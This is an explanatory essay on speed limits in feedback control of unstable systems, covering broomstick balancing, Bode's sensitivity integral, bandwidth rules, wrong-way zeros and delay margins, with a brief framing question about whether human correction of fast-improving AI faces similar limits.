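# Speed limits on controlling unstable systems, and whether they apply to human correction of AI

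## Feedback, instability and the speed of a controller

A broomstick standing upright on an open palm is the standard classroom example of an unstable system under feedback control. Left alone it falls, and the further it leans the faster it falls. A person keeps it up by watching the lean and moving the hand underneath. Stein (2003), a control engineer from Honeywell, reported that he could balance a long stick, had more trouble with a shorter one, and could not balance a very short one. A short stick falls faster than a long one, but the person's eyes, nerves and arm work at about the same speed with either. Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies feedback, turns this observation into limits that apply to every controller, whether it is a person, a machine or a computer program.

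Engineers call the system under control the plant, and whatever measures the plant and acts on it the controller. Here the stick is the plant and the person is the controller. The deviation is the difference between the plant's actual state and its desired state, which for the stick is its lean away from vertical. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) define feedback as a connection between two changing systems in which each influences the other. The lean of the stick determines how the hand moves, and the movement of the hand changes the lean. One of their early examples is the governor on a steam engine, a pair of spinning balls that move outwards as the engine speeds up, closing the throttle and slowing the engine again. They also warn that feedback can make a stable system unstable, causing it to oscillate or run away.

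### The unstable mode

The simplest unstable plant needs one number, x, for its deviation and another, u, for the controller's push:

x' = px + u

Here x' is the rate at which x changes and p is a positive constant. With no push, the solution is x(t) = x(0)e^(pt), so the deviation grows at a rate proportional to its size. Engineers call this an unstable mode with rate p, or an unstable pole. The deviation grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 1/p seconds (the time constant), and doubles every (ln 2)/p seconds, or about 0.69/p. If p is 2 per second, an error of one millimetre doubles every 0.35 seconds and reaches 40 centimetres after three seconds.

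Now let the controller push back in proportion to the deviation, u = -kx, where the gain k sets the strength of the push. Substituting gives

x' = (p - k)x

If k is smaller than p, the deviation still grows, but more slowly. If k is larger than p, the deviation shrinks at the rate k - p and the plant is stable. This condition sets no limit on how fast the plant can be. If the plant were a hundred times faster, a gain a hundred times larger would still stabilize it, because the controller in the equation measures x perfectly, acts instantly and can apply unlimited force. Speed limits appear only when the controller has the defects of a physical one, such as imperfect measurement, delay and limited force.

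### How fast a stick falls

For the broomstick, p follows from a short calculation. Suppose that all the mass of the stick sits at its tip, a length L above the palm, and that the stick leans by a small angle θ (in radians). Gravity accelerates the tip further in the direction of the lean by gθ, where g is 9.81 m/s². If the hand accelerates by an amount a in that same direction, it catches up with the tip, and the lean changes according to

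Lθ'' = gθ - a

With the hand at rest, θ'' = (g/L)θ. Trying a solution of the form e^(st) gives s² = g/L, which has two roots of equal size. The negative root describes a motion that dies away. The positive root is the unstable mode:

p = √(g/L)

This equation involves the acceleration of the lean, whereas x' = px + u involves only a rate of change. But the lean θ and its rate of change θ' can be combined into a single quantity, x = θ + θ'/p, which obeys x' = px + u exactly, with u = -a/(pL). To balance a stick well, a person has to respond to both the lean and its speed, since a stick that is nearly upright but already falling fast can be as hard to save as one that is leaning but not moving.

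A stick one foot long (0.305 m) has p = √(9.81/0.305), or about 5.7 per second, and its lean doubles every 0.12 seconds. A ten-foot stick has p of about 1.8 per second and a doubling time of 0.39 seconds. The doubling time grows with the square root of length, so making the stick ten times longer only about triples it. Stein used these two lengths to represent the experimental X-29 aircraft and the Chernobyl reactor in its last seconds.

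A real broomstick's mass is spread along its whole length. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show that a uniform stick behaves like one with its mass concentrated at two-thirds of its length, which raises p by about a fifth. The stick's weight hardly matters, because it enters their formula only as a ratio to the mass of the arm or body that moves it. They calculate that a 20 kg gym bar would be about as easy to balance as a light stick, though far more tiring to hold. Their finding that longer sticks are easier to balance is counterintuitive because people are used to tall objects being less stable. A tall wardrobe tips over at a smaller push than a low chest, but it takes longer to fall, which gives a controller more time to act. Leong and Doyle suggest testing the effect of length with an extendable pointer.

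### Delay and bandwidth

A physical controller acts after a delay, written τ, which is the time between a deviation arising and the correction taking effect. During the delay the deviation grows unopposed by a factor of e^(pτ). Leong and Doyle take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay for a person balancing a stick by eye. In that time the lean of the ten-foot stick grows 1.7-fold and that of the one-foot stick 5.5-fold. The effect of a delay depends on the product pτ, the delay measured in time constants of the plant, so a delay that is harmless with one plant can make control of another fail.

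Delay alone can make a sound controller fail. The University of Waterloo's *Inverted Pendulum with Delayed Feedback* describes an experiment in which a motor-driven base balanced a pendulum under a fixed control law while the experimenters varied the delay. Without delay, the pendulum stayed upright even when disturbed. It also stayed upright with delays below about 0.062 seconds. Past a certain delay, the same control law no longer guarantees stability.

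Besides delaying signals, components also blur and weaken fast ones, and engineers describe this effect by frequency. They treat any disturbance as a sum of smooth waves, some slow and some fast, and ask how the loop responds to each. They measure frequency in radians per second. One full cycle is 2π radians, so a wave that repeats once a second has a frequency of about 6.3 rad/s. Since p has the same unit, the speed of the plant can be compared directly with the speed of the controller. Bandwidth is the range of frequencies over which a component responds faithfully. A hand can follow a target that drifts back and forth every two seconds, but if the target shakes ten times a second, the hand lags behind and its movements bear little relation to the target's.

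Stein defined the available bandwidth, Ωa, as the highest frequency up to which the entire loop of plant, sensors, controller and actuators still behaves as its designer intended. The weakest component sets this limit for the whole loop. Above Ωa, the designer can count on little except that the response fades away. The hardware fixes Ωa before any design work starts, so a better control law does not raise it. Automatic Control LTH's *Lecture 7 FRTN10 Multivariable Control* (2019) lists errors in the plant model, measurement noise and limits on the control signal among the factors that limit the bandwidth a designer can achieve.

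Stein estimated the available bandwidth of a person balancing a stick at roughly 2 cycles per second, or 10 to 15 rad/s. The unstable mode of a ten-foot stick, at 1.8 rad/s, is between an eighth and a fifth of that, and the unstable mode of a one-foot stick, at 5.7 rad/s, is about half. Stein argued that a fast unstable mode (a large p) causes difficulty only when p is large compared with the available bandwidth, Ωa.

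A slow loop around a fast plant performs badly even when it does not lose the plant altogether. Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, prove this for a controller that acts only on the error, the gap between the target and the output. Suppose that the target suddenly moves by one unit. With an unstable mode of rate p in the plant, the error e(t) that follows must satisfy

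∫ e^(-pt) e(t) dt = 0

with the integral running from the moment of the change onwards. The error starts out positive, so it has to turn negative later for the total to come to zero, which means that the output must overshoot the target. The slower the loop, the larger the overshoot. If t_r is the rise time, roughly the time the output takes to get near its new target, the overshoot is at least

[(pt_r - 1)e^(pt_r) + 1] / (pt_r)

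The minimum overshoot is 11 percent of the step when the rise time is a fifth of the plant's time constant, 100 percent when the two are equal, and more than 400 percent when the rise time is twice the time constant. Seron and colleagues conclude that an unstable plant needs a fast loop, and that the loop must be faster when the unstable pole p is larger. They note that large overshoots in stable plants normally come from loops that are too fast.

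### Sensitivity and its complement

Overshoot describes the response to a single event, so engineers use the sensitivity function, S, to describe how a loop handles disturbances of every kind. At each frequency, the magnitude of S, written |S|, is the factor by which feedback shrinks or enlarges a disturbance. The controller removes nine-tenths of the disturbance where |S| is 0.1, leaves its size unchanged where |S| is 1, and doubles it where |S| is 2. S also measures how well a loop tolerates mistakes about the plant. According to *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019), an error in the assumed strength of the plant's response affects a feedback loop |S| times as much as it would affect the same system without feedback.

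The complementary sensitivity function, T = 1 - S, gives the share of a commanded signal that reaches the output, so a loop with T near 1 follows its target closely. It also gives the share of measurement error that reaches the output, because a controller cannot distinguish a false reading from a true one.

In symbols, let P be the factor by which the plant multiplies a signal of a given frequency, and C the same factor for the controller. Both are complex numbers, since plant and controller alter the timing of a signal as well as its size. If a disturbance d adds to the output y and the target is zero, then y = d - PCy. Solving for y gives y = d / (1 + PC), and therefore

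S = 1 / (1 + PC)

T = PC / (1 + PC)

A delay τ multiplies PC by another factor, which changes the timing but not the size. S and T add up to 1 at every frequency, with or without delay, so they can't both be small at the same frequency. A controller that suppresses a disturbance almost completely (S near 0) also passes on nearly all of its own measurement error (T near 1). Designers usually compromise by keeping T near 1 at low frequencies, where most commands and disturbances lie, and S near 1 at high frequencies, where sensor noise tends to dominate and it is best for the controller to respond very little.

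For the plant x' = px + u with the perfect controller u = -kx, the size of S is p / (k - p) for very slow disturbances and approaches 1 for very fast ones. A gain of k = 11p cuts slow disturbances to a tenth. As long as k is at least 2p, S never rises above 1 at any frequency, so feedback never makes matters worse. This result depends on the plant and controller being perfect. The response of a real plant and controller fades at high frequencies, and S must then exceed 1 at some frequency, by a theorem known as Bode's integral.

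### How the theory developed

Hendrik Bode, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked on telephone amplifiers. A long line has many amplifiers, so their small imperfections add up. *Network Analysis and Feedback Amplifier Design* (Bode, 1945) published notes he had written in 1938 and 1939 for an after-hours course for his colleagues, after wartime laboratories requested unexpectedly many copies. His integral covered only stable systems. According to Seron and colleagues, Isaac Horowitz applied Bode's theorems to control problems in 1963 and tried to extend them to unstable plants, but his extension was missing a term; James Freudenberg and Douglas Looze supplied the definitive version in 1985. The profession was slow to take notice. Stein recalled that during his training in the 1960s he met the stable form of the integral only once, in an optional reading, and that he first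 heard the unstable form in a 1983 talk by Freudenberg. He made it the centre of *Respect the Unstable* (1989), the first Bode Lecture of the IEEE Control Systems Society, which was not printed until August 2003.

People who develop AI systems also work in a loop. They notice a fault, decide what to do about it and change the system. If AI systems come to do more of the work that produces more capable AI systems, faults might grow faster than people can complete that loop. The question is whether human correction would then face a speed requirement like the one on the hand balancing the stick. The evidence is partly the rest of the theory and its record with human operators, aircraft and reactors, and partly material on AI itself: arguments, mathematical models, measured rates of change, and attempts to slow development or speed up oversight.

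## Bode's integral and the waterbed effect

Bode's integral is the amount a feedback loop amplifies disturbances minus the amount it reduces them, added up over all frequencies. In most physical loops, no controller can lower this total, and every unstable mode in the plant raises it.

The factors P and C describe how the plant and controller respond to steady waves. Engineers extend both to waves that grow or shrink, of the form e^(st), where s is a complex number whose real part is the growth rate and whose imaginary part is the frequency. A steady wave of frequency ω has s = jω, where j is the square root of -1. The product L = PC is called the loop transfer function, and is usually a ratio of two polynomials in s. Its poles are the values of s that make it infinite, and its zeros are the values that make it zero. The plant x' = px + u has P = 1/(s - p), which has a single pole at s =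 p. This is why engineers call an unstable mode an unstable pole.

### The theorem and its conditions

Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, states the theorem for a rational L with at least two more poles than zeros. If the closed loop is stable, then

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(p_i)

with the integral running over all frequencies from zero to infinity and the sum over all unstable poles p_i of L. Stein adds that the sum includes any unstable poles in the controller. If L has no unstable poles, the integral is zero. The real part matters for modes that oscillate as they grow. Such modes come in pairs, and each pair adds twice its growth rate to the sum.

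The number of excess poles measures how quickly the loop's response, L, fades at high frequencies. L falls as 1/ω with one excess pole and as 1/ω² with two. Chen points out in *Principles of feedback design* that the response of mechanical systems usually fades at least as fast as 1/ω, because motors take a force or torque as input and produce a speed or position.

With exactly one excess pole, the integral has a correction term, which *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* gives as

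∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(p_i) - πK/2

where K is the limit of sL(s) as s becomes very large. The perfect controller u = -kx is a case of this kind. There L = k/(s - p) and K = k, so the integral is π(p - k/2). It is zero at k = 2p and strongly negative at k = 11p, which is how that controller could reduce slow disturbances tenfold without amplifying any others.

This escape works only if the controller acts instantly. Seron and colleagues prove that with any delay τ in the loop, the correction term vanishes and the integral is again πp. The delay adds a ripple of roughly k sin(ωτ)/ω to ln|S| at high frequencies. The ripple's net area is πk/2, which exactly cancels the correction term. Shortening the delay moves the ripple to higher frequencies but doesn't change its area.

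### Why the integral is fixed

At an unstable pole L is infinite, so S = 1/(1 + L) is zero there, whatever the controller. The proof combines this fact with Cauchy's theorem from complex analysis: if a function has no singular points on or inside a closed path, its integral around that path is zero. The function to integrate is ln S, but ln S is infinite where S is zero. Seron and colleagues steer the path around those points. It is simpler to factor the zeros out, as they do for a related integral. For one unstable pole p, define

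S̃(s) = S(s) · (s + p)/(s - p)

The new factor cancels the zero at p. The point jω is equally far from p and -p, so the factor has size 1 on the imaginary axis and |S̃| = |S| at every frequency. The closed loop is stable, so S̃ has no poles in the right half-plane, the region where s has a positive real part. S̃ also has no zeros there, because p was the only zero of S in that region, so ln S̃ has no singular points there.

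The integral of ln S̃ up the imaginary axis from -jR to jR, then back around a semicircle of radius R through the right half-plane, is zero. As R grows, the straight part approaches 2j times Bode's integral. On the semicircle, ln S is close to -L, which shrinks at least as fast as 1/R² while the path lengthens only as R, so its contribution tends to zero. The logarithm of (s + p)/(s - p) is close to 2p/s, and its integral around the semicircle is -2πjp. Bode's integral therefore equals πp. Each further unstable pole adds its own term. When L has only one excess pole, L is close to K/s on the semicircle, which adds a correction of -πK/2 to Bode's integral.

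In *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, Abbas Emami-Naeini and Dick de Roover derive the integral without Cauchy's theorem. They write S as a ratio, with the open-loop poles in the numerator and the closed-loop poles in the denominator, then integrate directly. The more feedback speeds up the loop as a whole, the lower the integral. But if the open loop has at least two more poles than zeros, feedback can't change the sum of the poles, so it can speed up one mode only by slowing others by the same total amount.

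### The waterbed effect

For a stable plant with two excess poles, the integral is zero. If the controller makes ln|S| negative at some frequencies, ln|S| must be positive at others, and the total negative and positive areas must be equal. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pressing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise in another.

Suppose a loop cuts disturbances to a tenth at every frequency up to 1 rad/s. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is -2.3, so the loop must make up an area of 2.3 at other frequencies. If it spreads that area evenly over the next 10 rad/s, it amplifies disturbances there by 26 percent. If it spreads the area over only the next 1 rad/s, it amplifies them tenfold. An unstable mode with p = 1 per second adds π to the area the loop must make up. The amplification is then 72 percent over 10 rad/s, or about 230-fold over 1 rad/s.

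Automatic Control LTH illustrates the effect with a stable plant, P = 1/(s² + s + 1), which behaves like a weight on a damped spring, under a controller that pushes in proportion to the error. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 cut slow disturbances to a half, a third and a sixth. But raising the gain of this type of controller also amplifies disturbances near the system's new resonance, where the peak of |S| rises from 1.3 to 1.6 and then to 2.3.

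The amplification comes from delay. Each excess pole delays fast waves by about a quarter of a cycle, so with two of them the correction arrives about half a cycle late and adds to the disturbance it should oppose. |S| is 1 divided by the distance between the complex number L and the point -1. Lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) show that two excess poles always bring L within a distance of 1 from that point at some frequency, so |S| exceeds 1 there. In the slides' example, L = 2/(s(s + 1)), |S| peaks at about 1.8 near 1.5 rad/s.

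Stein read the integral as a conservation law: feedback moves ln|S| from one frequency to another but leaves the total unchanged. Control engineers had no name for the conserved quantity, so he called it dirt and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who has to pile the dirt he removes somewhere else. He aimed the comparison at colleagues who let software optimize their controllers, which he thought hid the limit without removing it. The software reduces |S| at the frequencies its settings favor, and a designer who never looks at S may not notice where it has increased.

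When a plant has several inputs and outputs, S is a matrix. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* extends the theorem to the determinant of S, whose magnitude is the product of the amplifications in the matrix's principal directions. The designer can shift amplification between directions as well as between frequencies, but unstable modes raise the integral by the same amount as before.

### Spreading the amplification thinly

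Because the integral runs to infinite frequency, a controller might avoid the waterbed effect by spreading the required area over so wide a range that |S| hardly exceeds 1 anywhere. For one unstable mode, an amplification of 1 percent over a range of about 316p would be enough. Stein reported that theorists sometimes argued for this reason that the integral was not really restrictive.

He replied that a thin layer of amplification is hard to build. To keep |S| at 1.01, the loop has to hold L at a distance of 0.99 from -1. L is then small, but it must keep a definite size and timing over the whole range rather than fade away. An unplanned response of 1 percent, from a bending structure or a slow valve, is enough to move L off that distance. Physical hardware isn't that predictable above the available bandwidth Ωa, where the designer can rely only on L fading. Nearly all the reduction and amplification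 therefore has to fit between zero and Ωa.

Seron and colleagues bound the area of ln|S| that remains at high frequencies. If |L| is at most δ at some frequency ωc, with δ below one half, and falls at least as fast as 1/ω² above ωc, then the area above ωc is at most 1.5δωc in absolute value. With δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.15ωc, which is small but not always negligible compared with πp.

### The smallest possible peak

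With a finite range to work in, the integral gives the lowest peak sensitivity, Ms, that any controller can reach. A maximum can't be lower than an average, so the peak is lowest when the amplification is even. Let |S| equal Ms from zero to Ωa and 1 above it. For one unstable mode the integral is then Ωa ln Ms = πp, and

Ms = exp(πp/Ωa)

Such a loop stabilizes the plant, but it amplifies every disturbance below Ωa and reduces none at higher frequencies.

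A high peak also means that a small error can destabilize the loop. The loop is on the edge of instability if L reaches -1, and the smallest distance between L and that point is 1/Ms. *Limitations for SISO systems* converts this distance into a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin(1/(2Ms)), which is the extra lag that the loop can tolerate at the frequency where |L| = 1. If the plant is unstable, the loop also becomes unstable when its gain drops too far. In the constant-S loop, a drop by a fraction 1/(Ms + 1) is enough.

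| Ωa/p | Lowest peak Ms | Phase margin | Fall in loop gain that destabilizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 43° | 42% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 31° | 35% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 12° | 17% |
| 1 | 23 | 2.5° | 4% |

The formula has no threshold at which control becomes impossible. With Ωa equal to p, a perfectly built loop would still be stable, but a 4 percent error in the strength of its response would be enough to make it unstable. Because the formula is exponential, the margin for error shrinks steeply once Ωa is only a few times p. Including the area above Ωa relaxes the limit slightly. If the loop gain has fallen to 0.1 at Ωa and falls as 1/ω² beyond it, the lowest peak could be up to 14 percent smaller than in the table.

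Stein applied the formula to the broomstick, using his estimate of 2 cycles per second (12.6 rad/s) for a person's available bandwidth. The peak is then at least 1.6 for a ten-foot stick, 4.1 for a one-foot stick and about 17 for a three-inch stick. His curves rise steeply for sticks shorter than a foot and a half. On this account, people fail with short sticks because the loop runs so close to instability that small imperfections in seeing and moving are enough to make it unstable.

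For a digital controller the upper limit is exact. Such a controller measures the plant at fixed intervals h and can't distinguish frequencies above π/h, known as the Nyquist frequency. In a companion paper on sampled loops, also called *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, Emami-Naeini and de Roover show that the integral then covers a finite range, so the option of spreading amplification to infinity does not exist. Between samples an unstable mode grows by a factor of e^(ph), and their formula makes the average of ln|S| over the range equal to ph. The peak is therefore at least

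Ms = e^(ph)

which is the factor by which the deviation grows between one measurement and the next. If the controller measures once per doubling time, Ms is at least 2. With the Nyquist frequency in place of Ωa, this is the same formula as exp(πp/Ωa).

Designers also want a loop to reduce disturbances, and that takes up part of the same range. For a more realistic target, Stein assumed an |S| that rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω1, stays level at Ms until Ωa and then returns to 1. Ω1 is the frequency up to which good performance is wanted. The integral over the rising part, where |S| = Msω/Ω1, is Ω1 ln Ms - Ω1. The level part adds (Ωa - Ω1) ln Ms. Setting the sum equal to πp gives

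Ms = exp((πp + Ω1)/Ωa)

Good performance up to Ω1 therefore raises the peak as much as increasing the plant's unstable rate by Ω1/π would. With Ωa = 10p, the peak is 1.4 if the loop only has to stabilize the plant, 1.5 if Ω1 = p and 1.8 if Ω1 = 3p. The loop reduces disturbances only at frequencies below Ω1/Ms, where the rising line is still under 1. Stein used the formula for the peak to judge the X-29's controls.

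### Two rules for bandwidth

Control courses commonly teach that a loop's bandwidth should exceed 2p. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least 10p. The rules differ because they refer to different bandwidths and allow for different margins of safety.

The 2p rule concerns the complementary sensitivity T, the share of a command that reaches the output. S is zero at s = p, so T = 1 - S is 1 there. In *Limitations for SISO systems*, the designer asks for |T| to stay below a peak M_T and to fade beyond a bandwidth ω_T, which amounts to

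|T(jω)| · |jω/ω_T + 1/M_T| < 1

at every frequency. By the maximum modulus principle, a function with no singular points in the right half-plane is never larger there than its greatest size on the imaginary axis. The condition must therefore also hold at s = p, where T = 1, and this gives

ω_T > p · M_T/(M_T - 1)

With a peak of 2, the minimum bandwidth is 2p. It rises to 3p if the peak is limited to 1.5, and to 11p if it is limited to 1.1. Automatic Control LTH uses the same inequality but teaches that, for a peak of 2, the loop must be faster than p. Its limit is p instead of 2p because it measures the loop's speed where the upper limit on |T| starts to bend down, which is at half of ω_T.

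The perfect controller with gain k = 2p is exactly at the boundary of the 2p rule. Its T is 2p/(s + p), so the output moves twice as far as a slowly changing command specifies, and the loop also doubles slowly changing measurement errors. Halving the gain brings the loop to the edge of instability.

The available bandwidth has to extend well beyond the loop bandwidth so that the loop's response can fade in a controlled way. Stein also wanted more safety, and he compared his curves with military flight-control specifications, which required a phase margin of 45 degrees, equivalent to a peak |S| of about 1.3. With Ωa = 10p, the lowest possible peak is 1.4 and the margin is 43 degrees, just short of the requirement. Accepting a peak |S| of 2 would reduce the required Ωa to only about 4.5p. This is still more than twice the loop bandwidth in the 2p rule, so a single design can satisfy both figures.

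A loop also needs more bandwidth when it must do more than stabilize the system. Seron and colleagues consider a loop that must halve disturbances over 70 percent of its bandwidth and never amplify any by more than a factor of √2. They report a minimum bandwidth of about 6.5p, but their inequality gives 10.7p with the same numbers.

Control can still work when a system breaks either rule. Even with 15 rad/s, the top of Stein's estimate for a person, only sticks longer than about 4.4 metres satisfy the 10p rule, and people balance much shorter ones, though with thinner margins than an aircraft designer would accept.

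### Plants that first respond the wrong way

In some plants, a correction first moves the output in the wrong direction. For such a plant, P(z) = 0 at some point z in the right half-plane. The controller can't cancel this zero without making the system internally unstable, so L(z) = 0 and S(z) = 1 for every acceptable controller. A controller that reacts quickly responds mostly to the wrong-way movement, and pushing harder makes matters worse. It has to be slow enough to wait for the true response.

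An unstable plant requires a fast control loop, but an initial response in the wrong direction limits how fast the loop can be. Johansson's *Limitations and Conflicts* gives the rules of thumb that bandwidth should be above 2p for an unstable pole at p and below z/2 for a wrong-way zero at z. A plant with both can satisfy these rules only if z is more than four times p.

The function S̃ from the proof of Bode's integral gives an exact bound. At s = z, S is 1, so |S̃(z)| = |z + p|/|z - p|. By the maximum modulus principle, |S̃| must reach at least this value on the imaginary axis, where it equals |S|. Therefore

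Ms ≥ |z + p|/|z - p|

The bound is 1.2 when z is ten times p, 1.7 when z is four times p, and 3 when z is twice p. The bound grows without limit as z approaches p.

Better hardware does not help here, because the bound does not depend on Ωa. Spreading the amplification thinly does not help either, because these plants also obey a second integral, which weights ln|S| at each frequency by z/(z² + ω²). Half of the weight lies below z and the rest fades at high frequencies, so amplification far above z hardly counts towards the total. In the strict form of the waterbed effect, pushing |S| towards zero over one range of frequencies drives it towards infinity elsewhere. Seron and colleagues credit Francis and Zames with proving this in 1984 for plants with a wrong-way zero. Even if such a plant is stable, a controller that cuts disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies up to z must amplify disturbances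 at some higher frequencies at least tenfold.

Automatic Control LTH uses the example of a bicycle with rear-wheel steering. A bicycle falls over sideways like a stick, and with a 70 kg mass centred 1.2 metres above the ground, its unstable mode has p of about 2.6 per second. Turning the handlebars affects the lean in two ways. The curved path produces a sideways force that grows with the steering angle and with the square of the speed V. The turning motion also produces an immediate force proportional to V and to how quickly the angle changes. These effects act in the same direction on an ordinary bicycle but oppose each other on a rear-steered one, so a quick correction first tips the rider further over. This creates a wrong-way zero at z = V/a, where a is the distance from the rear wheel to the centre of mass, 0.3 metres.

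At 5 m/s the zero is at 16.7 per second and the peak is at least 1.4. The peak is at least 2.3 at 2 m/s and at least 8 at 1 m/s. Near 0.8 m/s the zero and the pole coincide, so steering has no effect on the falling mode, and no rider or computer can keep the bicycle upright by steering alone.

A wrong-way zero can also come from the choice of measurement. Johansson asks students to balance a rod while watching only its base. For a rod as heavy as the hand that moves it, this puts a zero below the unstable pole, with p = √2·z, and the bound on the peak is 5.8. Seron and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an observer estimates the angle of a pendulum on a moving carriage from the carriage's position. The sensitivity of any such estimate peaks at 100 or more. They suggest measuring the angle directly instead.

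## Limits from delay, data rate and bounded effort

Bode's integral has the same total whatever the loop's delay, and it doesn't limit how hard the controller can push. Delay, limited force and limited information each restrict control separately, and the simple plant x' = px + u shows how. If p is 6 per second, Stein's figure for the X-29 at its most unstable, and the delay τ is 0.2 seconds, an uncorrected deviation doubles every 0.12 seconds and grows 3.3-fold during the delay.

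### Proportional feedback with a delay

A controller that pushes in proportion to the deviation, but τ seconds late, gives

x'(t) = px(t) - kx(t - τ)

A solution of the form e^(st) must satisfy s = p - ke^(-sτ), and the plant is stable if every such s has a negative real part. As in a loop without delay, the gain k has to exceed p, or the deviation keeps growing. But a delayed loop also fails if the gain is too high. Strong pushes then keep arriving after the plant has already turned back, and the loop swings more and more widely. At the highest gain that still works, the loop is about to oscillate steadily, so s = jω. The real and imaginary parts of the equation become

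k cos(ωτ) = p

k sin(ωτ) = ω

Dividing one by the other gives tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(pτ). For angles between 0 and 90 degrees the left side is always greater than 1, so a solution exists only if

pτ < 1

The stable gains then run from p to p/cos(ωτ), a range that shrinks to nothing as pτ approaches 1. With p = 6, the range is 6 to 12.1 for a delay of 0.1 seconds and 6 to 7.0 for a delay of 0.15 seconds. No gain works once the delay reaches a sixth of a second, so proportional feedback can't stabilize the example plant, which has a delay of 0.2 seconds.

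Good performance requires a smaller delay still. *Limitations for SISO systems* considers the best response that a delay permits, in which the output copies the command perfectly but τ seconds late. T is then e^(-sτ), and S = 1 - e^(-sτ) reaches a size of 1 at a frequency of about 1/τ. The loop can reduce disturbances only below that frequency, so its bandwidth should be below about 1/τ. Since the bandwidth should also exceed 2p, pτ should be below one half. The example cannot meet this condition, because its bandwidth would have to be both above 12 rad/s and below 5 rad/s.

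### Prediction and its cost

A more elaborate controller can stabilize the plant at any delay, provided that the designer knows both the plant and the delay exactly. Suppose that the delay lies in the actuator, so that a push ordered now acts τ seconds later. The controller has a record of the pushes it has already ordered, so it can calculate the deviation at the moment when the next push takes effect:

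x(t + τ) = e^(pτ)x(t) + (effect of the pushes already on their way)

If the controller orders a push of -k times this predicted deviation, the push takes effect at the moment the prediction was made for. The plant then follows x' = (p - k)x, as if there were no delay, and any gain k above p stabilizes it. The condition pτ < 1 therefore limits proportional feedback, not control in general.

The price of prediction is sensitivity to error. The formula multiplies the latest measurement by e^(pτ), so it multiplies any measurement error by the same factor, which is 3.3 in the example. Leong and Doyle prove that no controller in a linear loop can avoid this. T has to equal 1 at s = p, as in the derivation of the 2p rule. With a delay, T contains the factor e^(-sτ), which is e^(-pτ) at that point, so the rest of T must equal e^(pτ) there. By the maximum modulus principle, the rest of T must reach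 at least that size at some frequency. The delay factor has size 1 for steady waves, so T reaches it too:

peak of |T| ≥ e^(pτ)

Compared with the same loop without delay, the predictor multiplies |T| by exactly e^(pτ) at every frequency. With a gain of 2p, which is 12 in the example, the loop amplifies slow measurement errors by a factor of 6.6, up from 2 without delay.

A high peak in T also means that a small error in the model can destabilize the loop. At each frequency, the error can do so once it reaches a fraction 1/|T| of the loop's response. A 30 percent error at some frequency can therefore destabilize even the best possible loop for the example.

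If the plant also has a wrong-way zero z, Leong and Doyle's bound becomes e^(pτ)(z + p)/|z - p|, so the penalties from the delay and the zero multiply. A zero at 12 per second would raise the lowest possible peak in the example from 3.3 to 10.

The peak rises further if the loop has to suppress fast sensor noise. Seron and colleagues prove that, without wrong-way zeros, the weighted average of ln|T| over all frequencies is pτ, with weights proportional to p/(p² + ω²). T therefore also has a waterbed effect, in which lowering |T| at some frequencies raises it at others. In the example, keeping |T| below one half at all frequencies above 40 rad/s raises the lowest possible peak to 4.0. If the requirement starts at 12 rad/s, the peak is at least 7.3.

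A predictor also needs the assumed delay to be close to the true one. Lhachemi, Prieur and Shorten (2019), in *An LMI Condition for the Robustness of Constant-Delay Linear Predictor Feedback*, prove that a predictor built for a constant delay still works if the true delay varies around that value by a small enough amount. For the example plant with k = 12, a standard robustness test guarantees stability if the error in the assumed delay is constant and less than 1/(ke^(pτ)), or 25 milliseconds.

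### When the delay is unknown

Often the designer knows only that the delay is below some maximum. A controller's delay margin is the largest value for which the loop is stable at every delay from zero up to that value. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, studied linear time-invariant controllers, which are linear controllers whose settings never change. They proved that the delay margin of such a controller has an upper bound if the plant has any unstable pole other than at zero. For one real unstable pole the bound is

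2/p

which is 0.33 seconds in the example.

The proof replaces the delay with a filter, (a - s)/(a + s), which, like a delay, changes the timing of a wave but not its size. When a is very large, the filter has almost no effect. When a equals p, it cancels the unstable pole and hides the growing mode from the controller. As a falls towards p, every controller must therefore fail at some value of a no smaller than p, at some frequency ω. The filter's lag at that frequency is 2 arctan(ω/a), the same as the lag of a delay of (2/ω) arctan(ω/a). That delay is at most 2/a, and since a is at least p, it is at most 2/p.

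The example's delay of 0.2 seconds is longer than 1/p but shorter than 2/p. A controller can handle it by responding to the speed of the deviation as well as its size. If the push is -(6.5x + 0.8x'), the loop is stable at every delay up to about 0.26 seconds. But the loop becomes unstable if the push weakens by 8 percent, and it amplifies slowly varying measurement errors 13-fold. Middleton and Miller show that a controller can get arbitrarily close to the 2/p bound. They add that the controller in their proof may have poor margins in other respects and is not meant for practical use.

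For most other plants the largest achievable delay margin is still unknown. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2019), in *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay*, note that the corresponding problems for errors in the loop's gain or phase have been completely solved. Delay is harder because the lag it causes grows with frequency. The paper gives a looser upper bound of 2π/|p|, where p is the unstable pole furthest from zero, and develops methods for calculating a delay margin that is guaranteed to be achievable.

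The 2/p bound applies to a controller that must work over the whole range of delays. The conference paper *A closed-loop LTI SISO system with an unstable open-loop plant* reports that a time-invariant controller can stabilize an unstable plant at a delay longer than the bound. A predictor built for a half-second delay can stabilize the example plant at that delay, but by Middleton and Miller's theorem it must fail at some shorter delay.

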